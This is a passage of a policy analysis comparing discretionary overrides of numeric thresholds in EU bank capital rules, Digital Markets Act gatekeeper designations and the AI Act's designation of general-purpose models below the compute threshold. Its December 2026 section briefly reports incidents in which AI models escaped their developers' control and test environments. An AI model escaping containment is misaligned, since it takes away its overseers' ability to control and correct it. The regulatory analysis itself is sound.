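BaFin exercises its judgment mostly by calculating another score. Its national model has 17 indicators instead of the EBA's ten. It adds the number of payments a bank processes, for example, because a bank that handles many small payments can look unimportant when measured by their value. It also adds the current value of a bank's derivatives, which matters if someone has to sell them in a crisis. Any bank that scores 100 or more on this model becomes an O-SII, and BaFin says it corroborates the result with expert judgment.

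The low threshold probably matters more than the extra indicators. BaFin appears to set the capital requirement from the national model, since Goldman Sachs's European bank has a requirement of 1% although its EBA score of 365 would put it in the 0.75% band. If so, six of the eight banks added by judgment scored between 100 and 199 on the national model, which means each accounts for 1% to 2% of the German system by BaFin's measure. These six would fall well below the ordinary threshold on the national model, and also on the EBA formula unless the two gave very different results.

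VW Financial Services, the carmaker's finance company, is the newest of them. It joined the list in 2025 with a requirement of 0.25%. In the form's field for why each such bank is systemically important, BaFin writes that it assumes a bank is important if its score exceeds the threshold. That rule is clear, but it is a weak reason, because readers can't learn from it what would go wrong in Germany if VW Financial Services failed, or which of the 17 indicators put it on the list.

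### Two Austrian banks with many small savers

The Austrian reasons are more specific. The FMA added two banks because they hold a large share of the deposits covered by Austria's guarantee scheme, which would have to repay depositors if the banks failed. One is Volksbank Wien, which the FMA assesses together with the Volksbank group. The other is Steiermärkische Sparkasse, a subsidiary of Erste Group that the FMA assesses as an individual bank, so it doesn't appear in the table above.

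| | Volksbank Wien | Steiermärkische Sparkasse |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 260 | 162 |
| Importance for the economy | 265 | 149 |
| Complexity | 68 | 18 |
| Interconnectedness | 152 | 90 |
| Overall score | 186 | 105 |
| Threshold | 275 | 275 |

Both banks score low on complexity, which pulls down their average. But a bank with few derivatives and little foreign business can still have many savers. Steiermärkische Sparkasse has 1.62% of the assets in the Austrian comparison but more than 3% of the guaranteed deposits. The EBA score counts private deposits, but only as one of three indicators in one of four categories, and it doesn't distinguish guaranteed deposits from the rest.

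The FMA is concerned that a payout on that scale could overburden the guarantee scheme and the financial system. This is the kind of argument supervisors should make under the Basel principles, because it concerns the damage a failure would do and relies on a figure that others can check. But the FMA doesn't make the figure easy to check. Where the banks' scores on the optional indicator should appear on the form, it gives only the 3% threshold, so readers know that both banks exceed 3% but not by how much.

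According to the FMA's *Details about the Capital Buffer for Other Systemically Important Institutions (O-SII Buffer)*, the second step also considers whether the resolution authority could let an individual bank go through ordinary insolvency. A Basel proposal that relied on this would be open to challenge, because the Basel rules do not allow supervisors to consider resolution frameworks. The Austrian assessment concerns a particular bank rather than the quality of the framework, but the two are hard to separate.

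In its 2024 review, the FMA created a lower requirement for banks that qualify only through the second step, supervisory judgment, than for banks with high scores. The requirement is 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, which the FMA reduces to 0.45% to avoid overlap with another buffer. In 2022, the recommended figure for Volksbank was 0.9%, the same as for banks that qualified by score.

Austria also reclassifies a bank that crosses a threshold, in either direction, only if it is still on the new side at the next assessment a year later. Such a rule would have kept the French group BPCE on the G-SIB list in 2017, when it dropped off for a single year.

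The official count of two banks listed through supervisory judgment may be too low. Raiffeisen-Holding Niederösterreich-Wien scored 274, one point below the Austrian threshold, but stayed on the list. This is probably because the FMA also calculates a score that measures deposits and loans against Austrian totals instead of EU-wide ones, and uses whichever score is higher. The FMA describes this calculation as part of supervisory judgment and says it affected the outcome for the first time in 2025, but the form names only the two banks with guaranteed deposits.

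### Discretion that doesn't count as judgment

The authorities in Luxembourg and Malta reported no use of judgment, but both made choices that had some of the same effect. Luxembourg set its threshold at 325 instead of the standard 350, which brought in the local subsidiary of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, with a score of 345. Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, also ran a second calculation that included indicators for banks' links to investment funds and the fund assets they hold in custody, but no further bank reached 325.

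Malta's authorities changed the formula by raising the weight of importance for the economy from 25% to 40%, lowering the weights of the other three categories, and adding indicators for the deposits and loans of Maltese residents. They argue that equal weights don't suit a country whose main banks take local deposits and make local loans. The German authorities would have dealt with the same concern in the second step.

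The Maltese authorities also departed from their own score after calculating it. MDB Group scored 1,264, which corresponds to a requirement of 1.5%, but they kept the requirement at 1%. Their published explanation is sensible. Most of the group's complexity comes from a Belgian subsidiary, which is larger than the Maltese parent and not systemically important in Belgium. Under the Basel rules, though, this would be a downward override by a home supervisor, which needs the strongest justification. The decision appears on the Maltese form under the calibration of the buffer, a few lines below the statement that the authorities used no supervisory judgment, so a count of declared judgments would not include it.

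### The complaint about unequal treatment

Together, these choices produce large differences between countries. The next table applies each country's published bands to the same four scores. The comparison is rough because Malta weights its categories differently and BaFin seems to use its national model.

| Score | Germany | Austria | Luxembourg | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | None, or 0.45% with enough guaranteed deposits | None | None |
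| 400 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | None |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 1.75% | 3% | 2% |

Which country is strictest depends on the bank's share of the national system. Germany sets the highest requirement for a bank with 2% or 4%, and Luxembourg for one with 20%.

*Enhancing the ECB's O-SII framework* (Grodzicki, van der Kraaij and colleagues, 2025) found "unwarranted heterogeneity" in the requirements, meaning differences that neither a country's features nor other economic factors explain. It cites Sigmund's 2021 finding that national regulators' preferences help determine the requirements, and Dimitrov and van Wijnbergen's 2023 finding that banks' requirements did not fully match their contributions to systemic risk. A bank based in a lenient country has an advantage over its rivals when it lends across borders or bids for another bank.

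National scores also don't reflect differences in absolute size. In an example from Grodzicki and colleagues, one bank has €200 billion of exposures and another has €100 billion. Both do only domestic business and each accounts for a third of its country's banking system, so they get the same score and the same minimum requirement of 0.75%. If they were scored against the whole banking union, with business inside the union treated as domestic, the larger bank's minimum would be 1.5% and the smaller one's would stay at 0.75%.

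The ECB has acted on this criticism. It already had a minimum based on national scores, and in January 2025 it added one based on a bank's share of the banking union. The new measure discounts business inside the union by 66%, as the parallel score for G-SIBs does. Once the new minimum is fully in force in 2028, a bank that scores 80 on that measure will need at least 0.5%, and one that scores 1,000 will need at least 2.25%. If a national authority proposes less, the ECB will discuss it with that authority and may impose a higher figure. The ECB has also begun to publish the results, in *Other systemically important institutions* (2026).

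The ECB's minimum applies only to banks that national authorities have already designated, so it does nothing about a bank that an authority leaves off its list. The academic evidence that Grodzicki and colleagues cite also concerns requirements rather than which banks are listed. Their figures suggest that membership matters less for the union as a whole. Of the 90 O-SII groups they examined, the 24 largest account for about 72% of the union's total score and the other 66 for about 13%. A bank near the cutoff for a national list is usually small by that measure, though it may matter a great deal to its own country.

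The authorities defend these differences by saying that banking systems differ. The EBA says its guidelines support comparable assessments while leaving room for national features. That is a good argument for choosing different indicators. Luxembourg, for example, has a large fund industry, and it would be odd to ignore the banks that serve it. The argument is less convincing for different thresholds. BaFin designates a bank with 1% of the German system, while the FMA leaves out a bank with 2% of the Austrian system unless it has enough guaranteed deposits. BaFin could reply that 1% of a much larger system is more money and a bigger problem for the EU, but it doesn't make that argument on its form.

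### Who has to agree

The national authority proposes an O-SII designation, weighs the evidence and decides. The EBA collects the results in a list that it says has no legal significance. Supervisors who want to override a G-SIB score must persuade the Basel Committee and then the FSB, and the Committee says such cases should be exceptional. The EU guidelines set no such limit, so BaFin can add more banks by judgment than by score without breaking them.

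The EU and Basel rules differ less than they appear to. An authority that adds a bank to its O-SII list usually wants that bank to hold more capital, and the Basel rules are also relatively lenient towards a home supervisor that wants this. The greater risk in the EU is that an authority won't use its judgment to add a bank when it should, since no other body can designate the bank instead.

The American surcharge rule has no comparable step. The rule, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015, uses two scores. The first applies the Basel formula and cutoff to decide whether a banking group is a G-SIB. The second replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding. Each score produces a surcharge, and a G-SIB must meet the higher one. The rule doesn't let the Federal Reserve designate a group that scores below the cutoff, at 125 for example, or move a group to a different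 surcharge band because its score seems wrong.

The Federal Reserve does have a general power, elsewhere in its capital rules, to require more capital from a bank whose requirement doesn't match its risks, after giving the bank notice and a chance to respond. It could use that power on a G-SIB or on a bank just below the cutoff. But it would have to argue that the bank itself was riskier than its requirement implied, and the Basel rules exclude that argument. A bank below the cutoff would also still not be a G-SIB.

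## Designating digital platforms that miss the numeric thresholds

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law, limits how the largest digital platforms may treat rivals and customers. It calls these firms gatekeepers because other businesses have to go through them to reach the public. The European Commission can override the DMA's numerical test, much as it can for AI models, by exempting a service that exceeds the thresholds or designating one that misses them. Since 2023, it has exempted at least twelve services and designated one that missed the thresholds.

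### The numbers and what they stand for

The DMA covers "core platform services", including search engines, app stores, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. The Commission designates a firm for particular services, so Apple is a gatekeeper for its phone operating system but not for its messaging service. Article 3 sets three conditions for designation, and a firm that reaches the numeric thresholds for a condition is presumed to meet it.

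| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The firm has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
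| The firm's position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

The DMA's presumption applies only if a service reaches every threshold. This is stricter than the Basel score, where a high figure can make up for a low one. A service with 44 million end users falls outside the presumption even if it has a million business users. It also fails the third test, which repeats the second over three years.

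### Two ways to depart from the numbers

A firm that reaches the thresholds must tell the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The firm can argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", its service doesn't meet the underlying conditions. It must prove this, and can't do so by arguing that the service is efficient or good for consumers. If the firm's arguments clearly call the presumption into question, the Commission may open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

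In 2023, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued against designation on the grounds that its market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to established networks. The Commission designated it anyway, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in July 2024.

To designate a service below the thresholds, the Commission has to open a market investigation. It can consider the firm's size, its user numbers, network effects, advantages from data, how hard it is to switch to a competitor, and how the service fits with the firm's other businesses. Like the Basel ancillary indicators, these factors have no weights. The Commission should try to send the firm its preliminary findings within six months and finish within twelve. Missing the twelve-month target doesn't end the case, because the rule says only that the Commission "shall endeavour to conclude" by then, as quoted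 by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A designated firm has six months to comply and can challenge the decision in court.

The Basel Committee wants all overrides to be rare, whereas the DMA uses the word "exceptionally" only for exemptions. Under the DMA, the Commission must designate a firm that meets the three conditions but misses the numeric thresholds. However, the Commission only has to decide whether a firm qualifies this way if it opens an investigation, and it can choose whether to open one.

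### Apple's iPadOS

On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for its phone operating system, browser and app store. On the same day it opened an investigation into iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system (*Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*).

iPadOS missed the presumption on one number. According to *EU Commission designates iPadOS as gatekeeper*, a news report, it had eleven times as many business users as the threshold requires, or about 110,000. Its end users were close to the threshold of 45 million, and the Commission expected them to increase. Apple itself was far above the thresholds for turnover and market value.

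The Commission also found that Apple used its wider range of products to discourage people from switching to other tablets. Developers were tied to iPadOS too, because it had a large and commercially attractive user base and was especially important for some kinds of app, such as games.

This evidence bears directly on whether businesses can do without the service, which the user numbers only approximate. A developer with no realistic alternative depends on iPadOS whether it has 43 million users or 46 million. But much the same could be true of any popular operating system, so the Commission couldn't use lock-in alone to decide where to stop designating. iPadOS is a fairly easy case because it has a high number of business users and only narrowly misses the end-user threshold.

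The presumption requires a platform to stay above the user thresholds for three years. If iPadOS had first reached 45 million end users in 2024, it would have had to stay at that level through 2026 to meet the presumption. The override for UBS brought its higher requirement forward by one year. The Commission's override probably brought the designation of iPadOS forward by nearly three years, and by more if its user base would not have grown enough by 2024.

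The Commission announced the designation on 29 April 2024, after 237 days. Apple had until late October to comply. *Apple agrees to open iPadOS to third-party app stores in EU*, a report from the week of the decision, cited unnamed sources who said that Apple wouldn't fight it. Apple had already made the same changes to its phones, which made the decision easier to accept. *Apple's operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (European Commission, November 2024) explained that iPad owners must be able to choose their default browser and use other app stores, and that accessories such as headphones and smart pens must have effective access to the system's features.

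### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

More than two years passed before the Commission investigated another service below the thresholds. On 18 November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing power and storage to other organisations (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). It also opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud sector. Legislators wrote many of those duties with consumer services in mind, so designating a cloud service might achieve little if the duties do not suit it.

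The announcement said both services missed the thresholds for "size, user number and market position". The shortfall must be in users rather than the size of the firms, because Amazon and Microsoft are each worth far more than €75 billion and were already gatekeepers for other services.

AWS and Azure probably miss the user threshold because of how the DMA counts users. For cloud services, its annex counts end users who use the provider's services in return for payment. Someone who watches a film from a streaming company that rents its servers from AWS relies on AWS without being its customer, and so presumably doesn't count. A cloud provider could therefore support services that most Europeans use every week and still fall short of 45 million users. The threshold hardly measures the importance of AWS and Azure, though it suited iPadOS, which nearly reached it, reasonably well.

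On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both firms that it was minded to designate them. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it called AWS and Azure the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and gave these grounds:

| Condition | Commission's preliminary grounds |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | Both firms are already gatekeepers for other services; the cloud services have significant turnover, and their capacity and investment seem to have far outpaced competitors' |
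| Important gateway | Vast user bases, high switching costs and a large range of connected products; AI tools and partnerships now decide many cloud purchases |
| Entrenched position | Leading market positions over many years |

The AI evidence could support either side. The Commission accepts that AI is greatly increasing demand for cloud services, and a fast-growing market can give competitors an opening. But it says AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. The release gives no figures for this or for switching costs, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the case is. Amazon and Microsoft can examine the investigation file and reply. The Commission must also publish its final designation decisions, without the business secrets, whereas the Basel Committee never published that much about Nordea.

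Both firms objected. AWS warned of less investment and innovation in Europe, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Bloomberg. That is an objection to the DMA's duties and has little to do with whether AWS is a gateway. Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's cloud business and its Gemini AI.

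Microsoft's complaint wouldn't help show that Azure falls outside the law, but it does identify a drawback of judging providers case by case. The Basel Committee would have faced the same problem if it had tried to correct window dressing with overrides. The Commission could instead have used its power under the DMA to change how the annex counts cloud users, which would have applied the same test to every provider. That might have brought in Google or shown that its cloud business was too small. But a new count would have needed its own evidence and procedure, and even then a provider would have had to exceed the thresholds for three years.

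Foo, reporting for Reuters on the preliminary findings, wrote that designation would limit how far the two firms could favour their own products and require them to make their services work with other firms' services and let customers move their data. It would also significantly extend the reach of a law that the Commission had so far applied to services such as search, social media and app stores.

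The designation has missed its twelve-month target of 18 November. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 October that the decision was in draft. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect designation, but that the Commission had not confirmed it. Designation is therefore likely but has not happened. If it came in December 2026, the firms would have to comply by June 2027.

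### Counts in each direction

The Commission has exempted far more services than it has added.

| Date of decision | Services exempted although above the thresholds |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser |
| February 2024 | iMessage, Bing, Microsoft's Edge browser, Microsoft Advertising |
| May 2024 | TikTok Ads, X Ads |
| October 2024 | X (the social network) |
| February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps |

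These twelve include only services whose firms persuaded the Commission. They exclude Facebook Marketplace, which lost its designation in 2025 because it no longer had enough business users.

By May 2024 the Commission had designated 23 services that met the numeric thresholds, 22 in September 2023 and the travel site Booking.com later. The twelve exempted services also met the thresholds, so about a third of the 35 that did were not designated. The Commission had also designated iPadOS, which missed the thresholds, making it one of 24 designated services, or 4%. If only AWS and Azure were added, the share that missed the thresholds would be 3 out of 26, or about 12%.

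*Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (The Next Web, 2026) called the attempt to designate services below the thresholds unusual for a law built around hard numbers. Such designations are unusual, but departures from the numbers through exemptions have been fairly common, even though the law calls exemptions exceptional.

The thresholds may be low. Bing had enough users to meet them, but Microsoft could argue that it was tiny compared with Google Search. X also met them, but the Commission concluded that it wasn't an important gateway for businesses. If many such services meet the thresholds, exemptions will outnumber additions however careful the Commission is.

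A firm above the thresholds has reason to start the process itself, since it has to file a notification anyway, has the data, and saves a lot of money if it avoids designation. A firm below them has no duty to notify and good reason to keep quiet, so the Commission has to notice the service itself or respond to competitors or to a formal request from at least three member states. Banks in the Basel sample report their figures even when they score far below the cutoff, so supervisors know which ones are close. There is no comparable public list of platforms just below the DMA thresholds, so no one can calculate how often the Commission passes over a plausible candidate.

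### Why the Commission could act, and how much the cases prove

The Commission opens the investigation, weighs the evidence and makes the decision itself. It consults a committee of member states, but it doesn't have to persuade a group of foreign regulators, as a supervisor must in Basel. BaFin also decides alone, and it added more banks by judgment than by score. Both examples fit the idea that overrides are more common where fewer people have to agree, though the iPadOS case is only one instance.

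The procedure probably helped as well. The DMA lists the factors the Commission can use and gave Apple a defined chance to reply, so neither had to argue about whether the power existed. The target date has only a limited effect. It puts some pressure on the Commission to finish an open investigation, but it didn't prevent the cloud cases from overrunning, and it doesn't require the Commission to open one. The Commission missed no deadline by opening no investigations of this kind between September 2023 and November 2025.

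The firms' existing status as gatekeepers may have mattered most. In its cloud findings, the Commission used Amazon's and Microsoft's earlier designations as evidence of their impact on the EU market, which largely settled one of the three conditions. Apple became a gatekeeper for its phone software only on the day the iPadOS investigation opened, but its DMA duties for that software took effect in March 2024, before the Commission decided on iPadOS in April. All three investigations of services below the thresholds have concerned firms that were gatekeepers for something else, so the Commission has never used one to make a firm a gatekeeper for the first time.

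The one completed case shows that the Commission can designate a service below the thresholds in under eight months, and that a very large firm may comply. One case is too few to tell how often the Commission will do this. Even if it also designates AWS and Azure, three successes in three investigations would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes the three cases are independent, but the two cloud cases began on the same day, concern the same market and rest on much the same arguments, so they are closer to one case than two.

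The Commission also chooses which services to investigate, and presumably prefers cases it expects to win. A high success rate would therefore be weak evidence about the services it never examined. A firm with no existing designation would be a more informative case, because it would never have had to comply with the DMA and would have much more reason to fight designation.

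## The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the computing threshold

The AI Act's extra duties ordinarily apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, the European Commission has also been able to designate models below that threshold. No designation was publicly known by early December 2026, but for the first ten months the Commission had no expert panel to alert it to such models, and for the first twelve it couldn't enforce the rules.

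### What the threshold counts

General-purpose models, of which the language models behind chatbots are the best known, can do many kinds of task. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

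Developers rarely publish their exact computing totals, but for a language model there is a common approximation:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁵.

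Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the computing total counted toward the threshold includes what a developer uses for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. The recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do.

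### Notification and exemption

A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends.

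With its notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as one with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives no deadline for the Commission's answer. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tied these arguments to the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). On that reading, a provider couldn't avoid the classification just by showing that few people use its model.

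A provider below the computing threshold may also have to notify the Commission. The duty depends on whether its model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that it does. But Article 51 sets no benchmark score for deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones. A provider that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations can honestly conclude that it doesn't, and has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

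### What the Commission must show

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which are listed here as they stood in May 2026, with a judgment on how much each could add to the computing figure.

| Criterion | What it adds to training compute |
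|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Little, since it largely determines the compute |
| Quality or size of the training data | Quality is new information, size mostly isn't |
| Training compute, or estimates from cost, time or energy | Nothing, except where the provider hasn't disclosed the total |
| Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | A different yardstick for each kind of model |
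| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | The most direct evidence of capability |
| Reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Evidence of impact |
| Number of registered end users | Evidence of impact |

The AI Act's seven criteria for designation have no weights, and neither do the Basel ancillary indicators. The Digital Markets Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, as one of several thresholds. In the AI Act, reaching that figure settles one criterion, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment.

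The mention of biological sequences matters because models trained on them can be worrying with far less compute than language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a hundredth of the EU figure. But the Commission would first have to establish that such a model was general-purpose, and many biological models perform only one kind of task.

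It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. A hypothetical model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations scores well behind the leading models on every benchmark, but it is cheap, and 15,000 European businesses have registered to use it. The Commission could cite the words "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51, and recital 111, which mentions significant impact on the market through reach. The provider could cite the Commission's own guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025), which describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

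The provider's argument has merit, but accepting it would leave the two criteria on users with very little effect. The Commission would probably do best to show how the model's popularity creates a risk, for example by exposing thousands of firms to the same security flaw at once. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published outside research on the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues.

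The Commission can also designate a model that the provider has failed to notify it about. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page describes this power as covering models that already meet the requirements for the systemic-risk class. If such a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, designating it enforces the threshold and isn't comparable to a Basel override. Any later count of the Commission's designations will need to separate these from designations of models below the threshold.

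### Qualified alerts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must include a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

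That is a low standard of evidence, but an alert also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members can start preparing an alert at any time. However, the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who investigate a little-known model on their own initiative would apparently do so unpaid.

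The scientific panel would also depend heavily on public information. To get documents from a provider, the panel member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert once the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information first. It then either closes the alert or starts one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, such as requesting documents or evaluating the model. Designation isn't among the outcomes the regulation lists for those two weeks, so the AI Office could meet its deadline while the Commission took another year to decide whether to designate the model. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert.

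### The provider's side

A provider whose model is above the threshold can present its case when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 gives a provider below the threshold no matching right before the Commission designates its model, whereas Apple could reply to the Commission during the iPadOS investigation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights probably narrows this gap, because it gives everyone a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them, and a designation would be such a measure. The provider could also challenge the decision in the EU courts. But the Act doesn't specify how long the provider has to respond or what the Commission must disclose to it.

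From six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could make its first request on 1 September, and it couldn't simply argue again that the original evidence was weak. The most promising reason would be that other models had advanced so far that this one was no longer comparable to the best. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess.

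This procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52 provides no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class through the computing threshold, even if the model is old and far less capable than newer ones.

### Changing the number

The Commission can also amend the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires it to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. It can add benchmarks in the same way, which would give providers below the threshold a clearer test. The Commission has a separate power to update the Annex XIII criteria.

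The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, took effect that day, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Commission marks amended passages, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks. The National Law Review reported that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, while many duties for high-risk AI systems moved to later dates.

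### The record to December 2026

The Commission acquired the parts of this power at different times, and the dates affect what can be concluded from the absence of designations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on classification and designation begin to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the 60 members of the panel |
| 2 August 2026 | Alerts become possible and the Commission's enforcement powers begin |
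| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October 2026 | The panel holds a special meeting on models that escaped their developers' control |
| 23 November 2026 | The panel holds its second regular meeting |

*Article 51* and *Article 90* on artificialintelligenceact.eu give the start dates for designation and alerts. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to designate models for sixteen months. It had been able to receive alerts for only four months, while the iPadOS investigation alone took nearly eight.

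If the Commission designated one model every two years on average, at random times, the chance of seeing no designations would be about 51% over sixteen months and about 85% over four months. The lack of designations so far would therefore be unsurprising even if the Commission went on to use its power about as often as supervisors have used the Basel one.

There is no known alert from the scientific panel either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes the panel's work without mentioning one. The panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In November, its members were still deciding the scope of their first tasks, on subjects such as cyber risk and evaluations.

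The panel has the expertise. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. But most members work in academia, and the panel is part-time. The AI Office's capacity is also limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

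Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list was publicly known by early December 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of these models received additional questions about their extra duties in August, so the AI Office must have a working version.

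Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether any provider has won an exemption. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments or its own answer, so a successful exemption would show up only as a name missing from the list. Someone would need a good estimate of the model's training compute to notice that it was missing. The Commission may also have designated a model without announcing it.

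### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and more of it has generally produced better models. But a developer can improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

One way is to use a better method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would take about 9 × 10²³ operations in December 2026, less than a tenth of the threshold. The rate is uncertain and may have changed since 2023, but there is no doubt that the compute needed is falling.

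The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the approximation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training took about a twentieth of V3's computing time. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the most capable reasoning models.

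R1 would have been a serious candidate for designation if the power had applied that month, because it was nearly as capable as the best models and well below the computing threshold. It wouldn't be a candidate now, because the leading models have long since surpassed it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, another Chinese model with public weights, came out in July 2025, and the same approximation puts its training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

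Developers can cut the total further through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the legal total barely affects this. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, R1 would have produced 4 billion tokens. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so generating the examples took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or one part in 30,000 of the threshold. Most of the capability came from training the larger model, and Recital 111 doesn't mention the compute used for that.

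Developers can also use the compute when the model runs. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 reported that the model solved 74% of competition mathematics problems with one attempt at each. The figure rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts. The model's training was the same in all three cases. The legal total includes only computation done before deployment, so the extra attempts would not count.

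These weaknesses don't necessarily mean that more models will need designating. A model has high-impact capabilities only if it matches the most advanced models, whose developers also use better algorithms, distillation and long reasoning. If the leading models took 10²⁷ operations to train, a developer just below the threshold would need to be a hundred times as efficient to match them. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, that is a lead of about four and a half years.

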